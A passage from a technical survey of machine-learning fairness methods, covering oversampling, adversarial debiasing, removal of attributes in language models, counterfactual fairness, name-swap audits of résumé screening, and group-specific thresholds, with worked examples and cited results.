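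After Fair-SMOTE's oversampling, situation testing generally did not improve fairness further. It was more useful after variants that equalised base rates without enlarging the dataset, at least when they corrected for one attribute at a time. On COMPAS, situation testing removed up to half of the training records for some variants that favoured borderline parents, compared with at most 13% for Fair-SMOTE. The logistic regression case suggests that this is because these variants create more records close to the cut-off, where switching the attribute is most likely to change the prediction.

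### Tests on credit and other data

The effect of adding records depends heavily on which ones engineers choose. Porphirio, dos Santos and colleagues demonstrated this in *Analyzing Data Bias through Data Augmentation* with a deliberately lopsided experiment on credit card clients. Their 21,000 training records included 154 single women with a high-school education who had defaulted. The researchers oversampled only these 154 records, in one version to about 5,000, and added no women who had paid.

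Most of the linear models then predicted default for women much more often. The gap between the sexes was largest for a simple neural network, at 24 points in predicted defaults and 26 points in true positive rates. Two non-linear models, XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) and a support vector machine, barely changed. Porphirio and colleagues consider non-linear models safer for this reason, though the experiment covers only one dataset and one subgroup.

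*Measuring fairness of synthetic minority oversampling on credit datasets* (Raimundo, 2023) tested more ordinary uses of SMOTE and three related methods on four credit datasets, and warned that synthetic records can replicate discriminatory ones.

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Clifton report the most favourable results in *On Improving Fairness of AI Models with Synthetic Minority Oversampling Techniques*. Where the advantaged group was the majority, they added only synthetic records of disadvantaged people with favourable outcomes, until the two groups' base rates were about equal. To simulate label bias in the Adult data, they changed half of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes in the training set to unfavourable ones. Logistic regression trained on this data had a 67-point gap in true positive rates between the groups. Oversampling reduced the gap to 3 points, while balanced accuracy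 fell only from 73.7% to 72.4%.

Like reweighting, though, the method does not distinguish wrong labels from a real difference in base rates. It also failed in some cases, such as on medical-expense data, where a support vector machine trained with the synthetic records gave nearly everyone in both groups the unfavourable prediction.

Intharah and colleagues report that new SMOTE variants beat the original in 79% of the decided comparisons in papers by the variants' inventors, but independent studies found smaller gains with strong models and well-chosen cut-offs. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications oversample the data before setting aside a test set. Some training records are then interpolations of test records, which makes the results look better than they are.

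### Generative models and language models

A generative model learns the patterns in a dataset and produces new records from them, so the new records need not lie on the lines between neighbours. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) compared SMOTE-NC with four generative models on four datasets. Two were neural networks and one was a statistical model of how the features vary together. The fourth, CART, uses decision trees to fill in a record one feature at a time, drawing each value from similar real records.

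CART gave the best results in most cases, and SMOTE-NC performed about as well as the neural networks. CART took 1.3 seconds to train and produce 10,000 records, compared with 19 seconds for SMOTE-NC and more than 200 for the slower neural network. SMOTE-NC could not run on a Dutch census dataset that contained only categorical variables.

Group sizes again mattered as much as the method of generating records. On the Adult data, XGBoost trained on real records had a gap of 17.8 points between men and women in positive predictions. Fair-SMOTE's equal group sizes widened it slightly, to 18.8 points with SMOTE-NC and 19.4 with CART. Raising women's base rate to match men's improved demographic parity, narrowing the gap to 12.4 points with SMOTE-NC and 11.7 with CART. But with CART it also worsened equal opportunity, widening the gap in true positive rates from 5.9 points to 10.9.

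A generative model trained only on twelve people still has only twelve observations. A large language model could in principle add knowledge from the other text it was trained on, though it may also add stereotypes from that text. Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, had GPT-4 rewrite short sentences about people at work to change the gender. Automatic checks rejected rewrites that altered the label or contained stereotypes, and people reviewed about 5% of those that passed.

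The task was to predict whether a sentence mentioned cash. Without extra data, accuracy was 96.7%, with a gap of 7.2 points between sentences about men and women. Adding GPT-4's sentences raised accuracy to 99.1% and reduced the gap to 1.9 points. Swapping the pronouns and names instead reduced the gap further, to 0.7 points, but accuracy fell to 95.6%.

The task was unusually easy to check because a rewritten sentence keeps its label as long as it still mentions cash. A synthetic loan applicant has no such marker, and no repayment record to check the label against.

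## Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing changes the training itself and leaves the records as they are, whereas reweighting and oversampling act on the records before training starts. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) sets out the standard version, in which engineers train two models together. The predictor takes a person's features and predicts the outcome. The adversary takes the predictor's output and predicts the person's protected attribute. If the adversary does better than guessing, the output contains information about the attribute, and the next training step adjusts the predictor to reduce that information.

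The adversary receives the predictor's score, such as 0.63, and not just the final yes-or-no answer, because training has to calculate how a small change in the predictor would affect the adversary's errors. A yes-or-no answer usually doesn't change when the score moves slightly.

### The predictor's update

Each model has a loss, the penalty for its errors. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest, so ordinary training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. The adversary trains like this on its own loss. For the predictor, let g be the gradient of its own loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's parameters. The predictor then takes a step against

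g − proj(g) − αh,

where proj(g) is the part of g that lies along h, and α is a number that the engineers choose.

Suppose the predictor has two parameters, with g = (2, 3) and h = (1, 0). An ordinary step would lower both parameters, but lowering the first also lowers the adversary's loss, making the attribute easier to predict. Subtracting proj(g) = (2, 0) from g leaves (0, 3), and a step against that improves the predictions without changing the adversary's loss. With α = 0.5, the last term changes (0, 3) to (−0.5, 3), so the step also raises the first parameter a little and makes the attribute harder to predict. Using the last term without the projection would give (1.5, 3), and the step would still lower the adversary's loss.

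### What the adversary sees

The adversary's inputs determine which fairness measure training promotes. An adversary that receives only the score pushes the predictor towards demographic parity. For example, the first mortgage classifier satisfies equalized odds but not parity. Experienced workers make up 79% of the applicants it preselects and 72% of those it turns down, so the adversary could use its decisions to help predict age group, and training would keep changing the classifier.

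For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the recorded outcome. Among applicants who repaid on time, experienced workers make up 91% of those preselected and 91% of those turned down. Among applicants who did not, they make up 69% of both groups. Once the adversary has the outcome, the classifier's decision doesn't help it predict whether an applicant is experienced, so adversarial training doesn't push the classifier to change its decisions. For equal opportunity, engineers train the adversary only on records with the favourable outcome. Both versions rely on the recorded outcomes and inherit any label bias in them.

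Zhang and colleagues proved that the chosen fairness measure is satisfied if even the best possible adversary predicts the protected attribute no better with the score than without it. Their argument that training reaches this point depends on mathematical conditions that they acknowledge most neural networks do not meet.

The method can also use the protected attribute to offset group differences in features correlated with it. In a simulation, an ordinary logistic regression had coefficients of 0.7 for both group membership and a correlated feature. After training for demographic parity, the feature's coefficient was 0.6 and the group's was −0.6, which offset the feature's higher average in one group, a difference that would have remained if the attribute had simply been deleted.

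### The original result on census data

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data, using logistic regression to predict high incomes and aiming for equalized odds between men and women.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

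Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining gaps were not statistically significant. But the gap in true positive rates closed almost entirely through levelling down. The debiased model identified two more of the 590 high-earning women in the test data and 222 fewer of the 3,256 high-earning men.

### Unstable training

Each update to the predictor or the adversary changes the problem the other has to solve, so training may never converge. Zhang and colleagues called the method "hard to get right and often touchy". Their first attempts on the Adult data often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They got the published result by raising α during training while reducing the predictor's step size.

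Instability remains a problem in recent work. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that adversarial debiasing left a gap of 16.3 points (±7.5) in positive predictions between men and women on the Adult data. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) found that an adversary usually reduced bias in later statistical estimates but sometimes did worse than an ordinary model. The paper suggests that adding the adversary makes the gradient change too abruptly.

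Adversarial debiasing can work well. In *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025), it brought the ratio of selection rates, where 1 means parity, to between 1.00 and 1.03 on three datasets. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, and the results varied little between test splits. But a developer can't assume that a published setting will work as well on new data.

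### Recovering the attribute afterwards

A neural network that processes text first turns it into a list of numbers, called the internal representation, and then makes a prediction from those numbers. Engineers can attach the adversary to this representation, hoping to remove the attribute from everything the model computes afterwards.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training had removed the attribute. They trained networks on about 166,000 tweets to predict positive or negative sentiment, with an adversary that predicted the writer's race, which they inferred from dialect. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than that, with 49% accuracy. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its representations.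 This classifier identified race correctly 56% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that the network had never processed. Without an adversary, the figure was 64.5%.

The probe had the same design as the adversary. It may have succeeded because it learned from a fixed network, while the adversary trained against a network that kept changing. A stronger probe might recover more. Larger adversaries helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries at once reduced recovery to 54.8%, but with ten, the network failed to learn the main task.

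Even if a probe can recover the protected attribute from the representation, the final decisions may still be fair, because the last part of the network may not use the leftover information. That information matters more when engineers reuse the representation for another task. The adversary's failure to predict the attribute is weak evidence that it has been removed, so a newly trained probe is a better test.

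Removal also has a mathematical limit. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that erasing an attribute across the whole population conflicts with erasing it among people who share the same outcome. The reason is much the same as for the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. Suppose the average of any weighted sum of the numbers in the representation depends only on people's outcome, not on their group. If base rates differ, the two groups can have the same overall average only if the average is also the same for both outcomes.

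He et al. confirmed the problem on photos of faces and on chest X-rays. After a standard method had removed overall information about whether a patient had a chest tube from the X-ray data, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Combinations of attributes

Separate adversaries for race and sex can fail to detect disparities between subgroups defined by both. Suppose four subgroups are equally large, and a model selects 20% of Black women and white men but 40% of Black men and white women. The selection rate is 30% for each race and each sex, so the decision doesn't help predict either attribute alone, though it does help predict the combination.

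An adversary that predicts every combination of protected attributes could detect intersectional discrimination, but it would have few examples of some subgroups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) counts 10 men in their sixties of "other" race in the Adult data and six Native American men aged 25 to 45 in COMPAS. Such small groups also contribute almost nothing to the adversary's average loss, so training does little to make the predictor fair to them.

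Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, tested whether it helps to give a debiasing method combinations of protected attributes. Their two methods can use either separate attributes or combinations, as adversarial debiasing can, although neither method uses an adversary. The first, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from a finished representation, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats. The second trains the whole model while limiting how far each group's true positive rate may differ from the overall rate.

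One task was to detect hate speech in tweets, with 23,000 training examples and four two-valued attributes of the tweet's author: gender, age, location and race. These give eight single-attribute groups and 16 full combinations. Adding partial combinations, such as older women of any race and location, makes 80 overlapping groups. The researchers measured the gap between each group's true positive rate and the overall rate. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for the fairest models that lost at most about 10% of their predictive performance on development data.

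| Groups used in the correction | Projection, worst gap | Projection, average gap | Constraints, worst gap | Constraints, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.8 | 10.2 | 33.8 | 10.2 |
| 8 single-attribute groups | 24.2 | 7.6 | 27.4 | 3.1 |
| 16 full combinations | 25.8 | 6.4 | 17.2 | 4.3 |
| All 80 groups | 19.9 | 5.4 | 15.0 | 4.7 |

Both methods had the smallest worst-case gap when they used all 80 groups. The constrained model that used only single attributes had the best average, but one subgroup was still 27.4 points from the overall rate.

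The advantage held only partly on a second task, distinguishing nurses from surgeons by their biographies, with gender and the wealth of the person's country as attributes. Projection again had its smallest worst-case gap with all the groups (22.4 points, against 29.1 with single attributes). But the constrained model had its smallest gap with single attributes (10.2 points, against 13.7 with all the groups). The scarcity of nurses from poorer countries may be part of the reason, since 97.5% of the nurses came from wealthy ones.

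Removing the directions for many groups can also destroy useful information. On the hate-speech task, a simple version of projection removed 80 directions per round, and performance collapsed after four rounds. Subramanian and colleagues avoided this by removing only the main direction that the classifiers shared.

Combining corrections for single attributes can make intersectional bias worse. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) found this in word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Removing the sum or average of the separate attributes' bias directions left more intersectional bias than making no correction.

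### Removing demographic information inside language models

Hidden attributes have become a more pressing problem now that large language models screen job applications. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine models résumés without explicit identifying details. The models inferred the intended ethnocultural group about 76% of the time on average, though their scores differed very little between groups. Instructing models to ignore an attribute is not a reliable remedy either. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women in a Japanese hiring test even when instructed to disregard name and gender.

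Researchers have therefore tried to edit the representations directly. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used invented applicants whose names suggested their race. In Google's small Gemma model, they located a set of directions that encoded race and replaced each applicant's values along them with the average across races. This cut their measure of racial differences in decisions by 57% for university admissions and 38% for hiring. In admissions, it also reversed the gap between Black and white applicants, raising the acceptance rate for Black applicants from 50% to 63% and lowering the rate for white applicants from 62% to 57.5%.

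The edit was fragile. It did not work for hiring decisions in Meta's LLaMA model. When Gemma received the admissions profiles as bulleted lists, the directions learned from ordinary prose no longer worked, and the edited model rejected nearly every applicant.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) had much better results in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They found that adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. To correct this in four open models, they used a separate set of synthetic examples to compute the average difference in internal activations between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. These differences gave them a race direction and a gender direction, and they moved the activations for every input to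 the midpoint along both. For example, if Black candidates average 4 along the race direction and white candidates average 2, every candidate is set to 3.

Bias fell below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. The edit also worked when college affiliation was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer can use this method only with access to the model's internals.

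Nguyen and Tan tested only race. Karvonen and Marks corrected for race and gender together but left combinations to future work. Their edit should be enough if the effect of being a Black woman is the effect of race plus the effect of gender. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) offers some support for that assumption. It audited 13 open models using invented Indian personas and found effects beyond such a sum in only 3.0% of 738 subgroups. But that is still about 22 subgroups per model, and the audit examined the models' scores, not their representations.

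A model that makes equal decisions across groups can also retain information about those groups that later changes bring back into its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. Approval rates were equal, but the difference in how the models internally represented the names grew through most of the network. Amplifying this difference and adding it back in the middle layers reversed nearly all decisions in some conditions. This intervention is artificial, but retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer also made a model consistently biased. This study also covered only race.

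Most of these methods need examples labelled by group. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead removed the directions in a model's representations that varied most closely with users' self-descriptions. In predicting whether online answers were helpful, this often matched or beat removal based on labels. A single edit can cover several attributes, including some that nobody has listed, but the researchers did not test it on hiring.

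Audits of hiring models already cover combinations of race and gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names to represent eight such groups, including Asian women and white men. Running this kind of audit before and after editing a model would show whether removing race and gender separately also closes the gaps between the eight groups.

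## Counterfactual methods

Counterfactual methods estimate what a model would have predicted if a person's protected attribute had been different. Adversarial debiasing needs only data on groups, but counterfactual methods also need an account of how the attribute shaped the rest of the person's record, because a female applicant might have had a different career as a man. Engineers sometimes also use estimates of the attribute's effect on individuals to correct wrong labels.

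### Counterfactual fairness in three steps

The main definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features x and attribute a, and for any other value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

U stands for the person's unobserved traits, which the protected attribute A does not affect. The subscript A←a′ means that the attribute takes the value a′ and everything it causes changes accordingly. The predictions must have the same distribution whether the attribute keeps its actual value or takes the value a′.

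The calculation needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose a company gives job applicants 10 points per year of work experience and hires anyone who scores at least 75. Its graph has arrows from sex to experience, from unobserved traits such as drive and luck to experience, and from experience to hiring. Men average eight years of experience and women six, because earlier employers often turned women down. With A = 1 for women and 0 for men,

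experience = 8 − 2A + U.

A woman with seven years of experience scores 70, and the company rejects her. The counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Infer her unobserved traits. U = 7 − (8 − 2) = 1, so she has one year more than the average woman.
2. Change the attribute. A becomes 0, and U stays at 1.
3. Recompute what depends on the attribute. Her experience becomes 8 + 1 = 9 years, and her score becomes 90.

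The company would have hired the same applicant if she had been a man, so its rule is not counterfactually fair, even though it does not use sex. A fair rule would score 8 + U, which adds two years to every woman's record. She then scores 90 in both cases. But this rule has to use the applicant's sex, which could expose the company to the legal liability that worried Kamiran and Calders.

Counterfactual fairness also rules out some perfectly accurate predictions. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire people from one group, who default on their loans as a result. A model that predicts every default correctly satisfies equalized odds but is not counterfactually fair, because group membership caused some of the defaults.

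Kusner and colleagues tried the method on survey data for 21,790 American law students, predicting their first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex had affected both entrance-exam scores and earlier grades, so the model could not use either directly. They subtracted the part of each that race and sex predicted and used the remainder. The typical prediction error was 0.918, about 5% higher than the 0.873 for a model with all the features. A version with weaker assumptions, which inferred a single unobserved trait called "knowledge", had an error of 0.929.

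These results depend on the assumed equations. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not generally show which set is right. Nobody can observe the same applicant as both a woman and a man. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) adds that models which treat the unobserved influences as independent often cannot capture the correct counterfactuals.

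It is also unclear how much the definition adds to demographic parity. In the hiring example, if U has the same distribution for both sexes, the fair rule selects women and men at the same rate. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that counterfactually fair algorithms always satisfy parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. In the paper's tests on several datasets, two simple benchmarks beat three counterfactual algorithms on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. Kusner and colleagues had already noted that counterfactual fairness implies parity if a person's record determines U exactly, but need not imply it if several values of U fit the same record.

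### Swapping names and pronouns

Counterfactual data augmentation is a simpler method for text and needs no causal graph. Engineers copy each training document, swap the names and pronouns, keep the label and train on both versions. Karri and Mallireddy compared this kind of swap with their GPT-4 rewrites.

Applied to the woman with seven years of experience, the swap gives a different result from the three steps.

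| | Actual résumé | Name swapped | Full counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Anna | Adam | Adam |
| Years of experience | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Score | 70 | 70 | 90 |

Training on both versions teaches a model to ignore the name, but it doesn't correct for the two years of experience that women lost on average, so the average man still scores 80 and the average woman 60. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) applies the same distinction to discrimination complaints. A traditional test compares Anna with men who have seven years of experience, while the counterfactual test compares her with men who have nine.

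The swap can also leave other clues to the attribute in the text. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious indicators of race and gender from real applications for teaching jobs. Language models could still infer both accurately from what remained, and the ratios between the groups' selection rates changed little.

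### Deciding which effects are unfair

The full counterfactual treats every effect of sex as unfair, while the name swap corrects only for the effect of the name. Path-specific fairness covers the cases in between. Engineers mark each path through the graph from the attribute to the decision as fair or unfair, and change the attribute only along the unfair paths.

Suppose refusals by earlier employers account for 1.5 of the two missing years, and women's own choices to work part-time account for the other 0.5. If the company considers only the refusals unfair, Anna's counterfactual experience is 8.5 years and her score is 85. The same résumé can therefore earn 70, 85 or 90 points, depending on which causes the company considers unfair, and it cannot determine that from the data. The company also has to estimate how many of the missing years are due to each cause, and most personnel records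 would not show this.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the standard example. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. This gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Kusner and colleagues judge the overall gap acceptable if the choice of department was under the applicant's control. But if social pressure steered women away from mathematics, a university might reasonably consider the resulting gap unfair.

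A single attribute can also have both kinds of effect on the same decision. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that considers race's effect on applicants' preparation acceptable, but not its effect on test scores through access to coaching.

### Race and sex together

An attribute's effect may depend on another attribute. Suppose an employer's past ratings, for equally able applicants, averaged 70 for white men, 64 for white women, 66 for Black men and 55 for Black women. White women averaged 6 points less than white men, and Black men averaged 4 points less. If these two effects added up, Black women would average 60. Their actual average is 5 points lower because of an interaction, a penalty that applies only to the combination of being Black and being a woman.

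| | Past rating | Separate effects removed | Interaction also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| White women | 64 | 70 | 70 |
| Black men | 66 | 70 | 70 |
| Black women | 55 | 65 | 70 |

Fitting an additive model to all four groups moves the error to white women and Black men. If the groups are equally large, the model estimates penalties of 8.5 points for women and 6.5 for Black people. Correcting for these penalties brings Black women level with white men at 70, but puts white women and Black men at 72.5.

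Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, therefore include interactions in the causal equations. For gender G and race R, each equation contains

η₁G + η₂R + η₁₂GR,

where η₁₂ is the extra effect of the combination. The same terms can appear in the equation for an intermediate variable such as experience. After estimating the equations, the researchers compute the score each person would have had as a member of one reference subgroup, usually the most disadvantaged, and rank everyone by these scores.

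One test of this method used simulated applicants to a moving company. Women could lift less weight on average, which the researchers accepted as a legitimate reason for a lower ranking. Women and Black applicants also received lower qualification scores for no legitimate reason. White men were 40% of the applicants but 62–64% of those at the top of the original ranking, while Black women were 14% of the applicants and 3–9% of those at the top.

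In the counterfactual ranking, Black men's share of the top positions was 1.5 times their share of applicants, while white men's was just over their share of applicants. Race did not affect lifting ability in this simulation, so a perfect correction would have selected Black and white men at about equal rates. The estimated correction apparently overcorrected. The simulation also gave gender and race only separate effects, so it did not test the interaction term.

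Yang and colleagues also ranked 4,162 people in the COMPAS data from lowest to highest predicted risk, as if to prioritise them for release. When they treated prior arrests as a legitimate factor, the first 500 places included no white men. When they treated arrests as a product of discrimination, all 500 went to Black people. Both rankings were less proportional than the original by a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list.

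Small subgroups make the interaction hard to estimate. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and the data include 12 Black women, the standard error of η₁₂ is at least 15/√12, or 4.3 points. The 5-point penalty in the table could then easily be due to chance. With more attributes, engineers also have to decide which of the many possible interactions to include.

### When the graph goes out of date

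A causal graph describes how employers, schools and courts behaved while the data accumulated. Suppose a new law makes employers count parental leave as work experience, and women's average experience rises from 6 years to 7.5. A company that still uses the old equation adds two years to every woman's record, although the gap with men is now only half a year. A woman with seven years of experience then scores 10 × (7 + 2) = 90, while the updated equation would give her 10 × (7 + 0.5) = 75. The graph's arrows can also change. For example, if recruiters stop seeing applicants' names, a direct arrow from sex to the hiring decision may disappear.

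The company could notice the first kind of change. Under the old equation, U should average zero among women, but it would now average 7.5 − 6 = 1.5. A change in the reasons for the gap would be harder to detect. If employers stopped turning women down but more women chose part-time work, the gap could stay at two years and every average would still fit the old equation. A company that treats only refusals as unfair would then be correcting for discrimination that had ended. Kusner and colleagues advise treating causal models as "provisional" and revising them if new data contradict them, but here the data on experience would not contradict the old model.

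### Whether race or sex can be a cause

The second of the three steps changes a person's sex and leaves the other equations as they were. This assumes that sex is modular, meaning that one can change it separately from the other variables. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that social categories are not modular.

They use religion as an analogy. A causal graph could have arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass. But this belief and practice are part of what Catholicism is, so being Catholic does not cause them in the way a thrown rock breaks a window. If all Catholics started going to a Saturday service at a temple instead, "Catholic" would still be the same category in the graph, with the same other effects.

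Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex works the same way. The expectation that men study mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a society, and it also makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. A graph with an arrow from sex to choice of department treats sex as a bodily trait that could keep its meaning without that expectation. In the hiring example, the two missing years would be part of women's social position, and "the same applicant as a man" would have no clear meaning.

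In 2017, Kusner and colleagues defended treating race and sex as causes, which was already controversial. In their view, changing someone's race or sex in a model is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible on its own, even if nobody could make them all at once. For instance, an experiment can change how employers perceive applicants' race by randomising the names on job applications. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws intact and trace a difference back to different starting conditions. These counterfactuals do not require social categories to be modular.

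Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) reply more directly in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its exact shade, but the colour still causes the pecking. Colour and shade describe the same thing at two levels of detail, so it is a mistake to put both in one graph as separate causes. They treat race as a similar high-level summary of features such as ancestry, appearance, name and social position. Changing someone's race in the model means changing the features that make it up.

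This reply seems to me to answer the claim that causal models of discrimination are incoherent, but it leaves engineers with a difficult choice.

Modellers have to list the features that make up race or sex, and different lists can give different corrections from the same data. Mossé and colleagues accept that the choice involves moral judgments and want modellers to state it openly. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise argues that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

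### Policies that every party would reject

Even when people agree on the causal graph, the resulting decisions can be poor. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college with 100,000 applicants from two racial groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities and lower average test scores. Everyone with a say in admissions wanted more graduates, and nobody opposed diversity, though they differed in how much they valued it.

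For each of several causal definitions of fairness, the researchers computed the best admissions policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group, so every party would prefer it. They proved that such a preferable policy exists for almost every possible distribution of applicants under most of the definitions, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness. For the least demanding definition, they proved this only in some common cases.

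In the simulation, counterfactual fairness required the college to admit students by a lottery in which everyone had the same chance. The college knows only race and test score, and a student with any given score might have had any other score if their race had been different. The definition requires a student's chance of admission to equal the average chance across these alternatives. The average for the student with the highest chance can equal that maximum only if every alternative has the same chance, so everyone in the other group must have it too. By the same argument, so must everyone in the student's own group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

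The hiring example avoids this result because it assumes that changing any woman's sex adds exactly two years to her experience. The law-school model that used remainders makes the same kind of assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

The result applies only to people who judge a policy by its graduates and its diversity. Someone who objects in principle to any influence of race on admissions could still prefer the lottery. A similar result holds for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not limited to causal definitions. The policies that pass the test rank applicants within each group and set a separate cut-off for each.

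### Name-swap tests of résumé screening

Researchers also use name swaps to test finished models. They submit the same application under different names and compare the scores, as social scientists have long done with human employers. Gaebler and colleagues took real applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They also replaced the applicants' colleges with large, diverse Texas universities, since a historically Black college could suggest a different race from the new name.

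Eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all available by early 2024, rated the applications. They rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants.

By contrast, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports that Wilson and Caliskan found models preferred résumés with white-associated names to those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests, with the strongest bias against Black men. An and colleagues found that several leading models scored women higher but Black men lower. An audit of race alone or gender alone could miss this combination. The models and tasks differed between studies, so a favourable result for one system is weak evidence about another.

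Webster tested eight platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in versions available in mid-2025. Each rated three invented résumés under 18 names, three times per name. Bias persisted, but it varied with the job and the combination of race and gender. In a second experiment, several models with little apparent bias could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A model that gives everyone much the same score will pass a name-swap test even though it is useless for hiring.

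Scores also vary by chance, so comparing a single pair of résumés proves little. In 13 of Webster's 39 combinations of model and job, ratings shifted significantly between repeated runs, in one case by 9.1 points.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They had language models write résumés for 100 invented candidates, then add signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. For every variant, changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the tolerance they used. Two measures of the ranking gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral résumés. Each variant changed only one kind of characteristic, so the test could not detect intersectional bias.

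These tests detect bias but do not remove it. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried to use one to correct decisions as well, with census and COMPAS records in place of résumés. The method gives each person the advantaged group's values for the protected attributes, recalculates the score and flags any decision that changes. On the census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions it ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers selected cases by group. The study's design partly explains this result, because the same recalculation defines who counts as harmed. Correcting the flagged decisions brought the groups' selection rates closer together, but not close enough to pass the four-fifths rule. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which the method treats as signs of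 merit and leaves unchanged, although they correlate with the protected attributes.

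## Group-specific thresholds set after training

Threshold adjustment means explicitly choosing a cut-off for each group on the scores of a finished model. Reweighting can also shift two groups' cut-offs, but without anyone choosing them. Hardt and colleagues set out the standard method for threshold adjustment in 2016, in the same paper that defined equalized odds and equal opportunity.

Engineers need past cases with a score, a group and a recorded outcome to choose the cut-offs, but they need only the score and the group to apply them.

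### Finding a common point

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom would repay, and the scores predict repayment much better for A than for B.

| Approve at or above | A, true positive rate | A, false positive rate | B, true positive rate | B, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60% | 2% | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
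| 30 | 98% | 40% | 90% | 60% |

A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every cut-off. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so one fixed cut-off per group is enough. With cut-offs of 50 for A and 30 for B, the lender approves 90% of reliable applicants in both groups, but it also approves 60% of unreliable applicants in B and only 10% in A.

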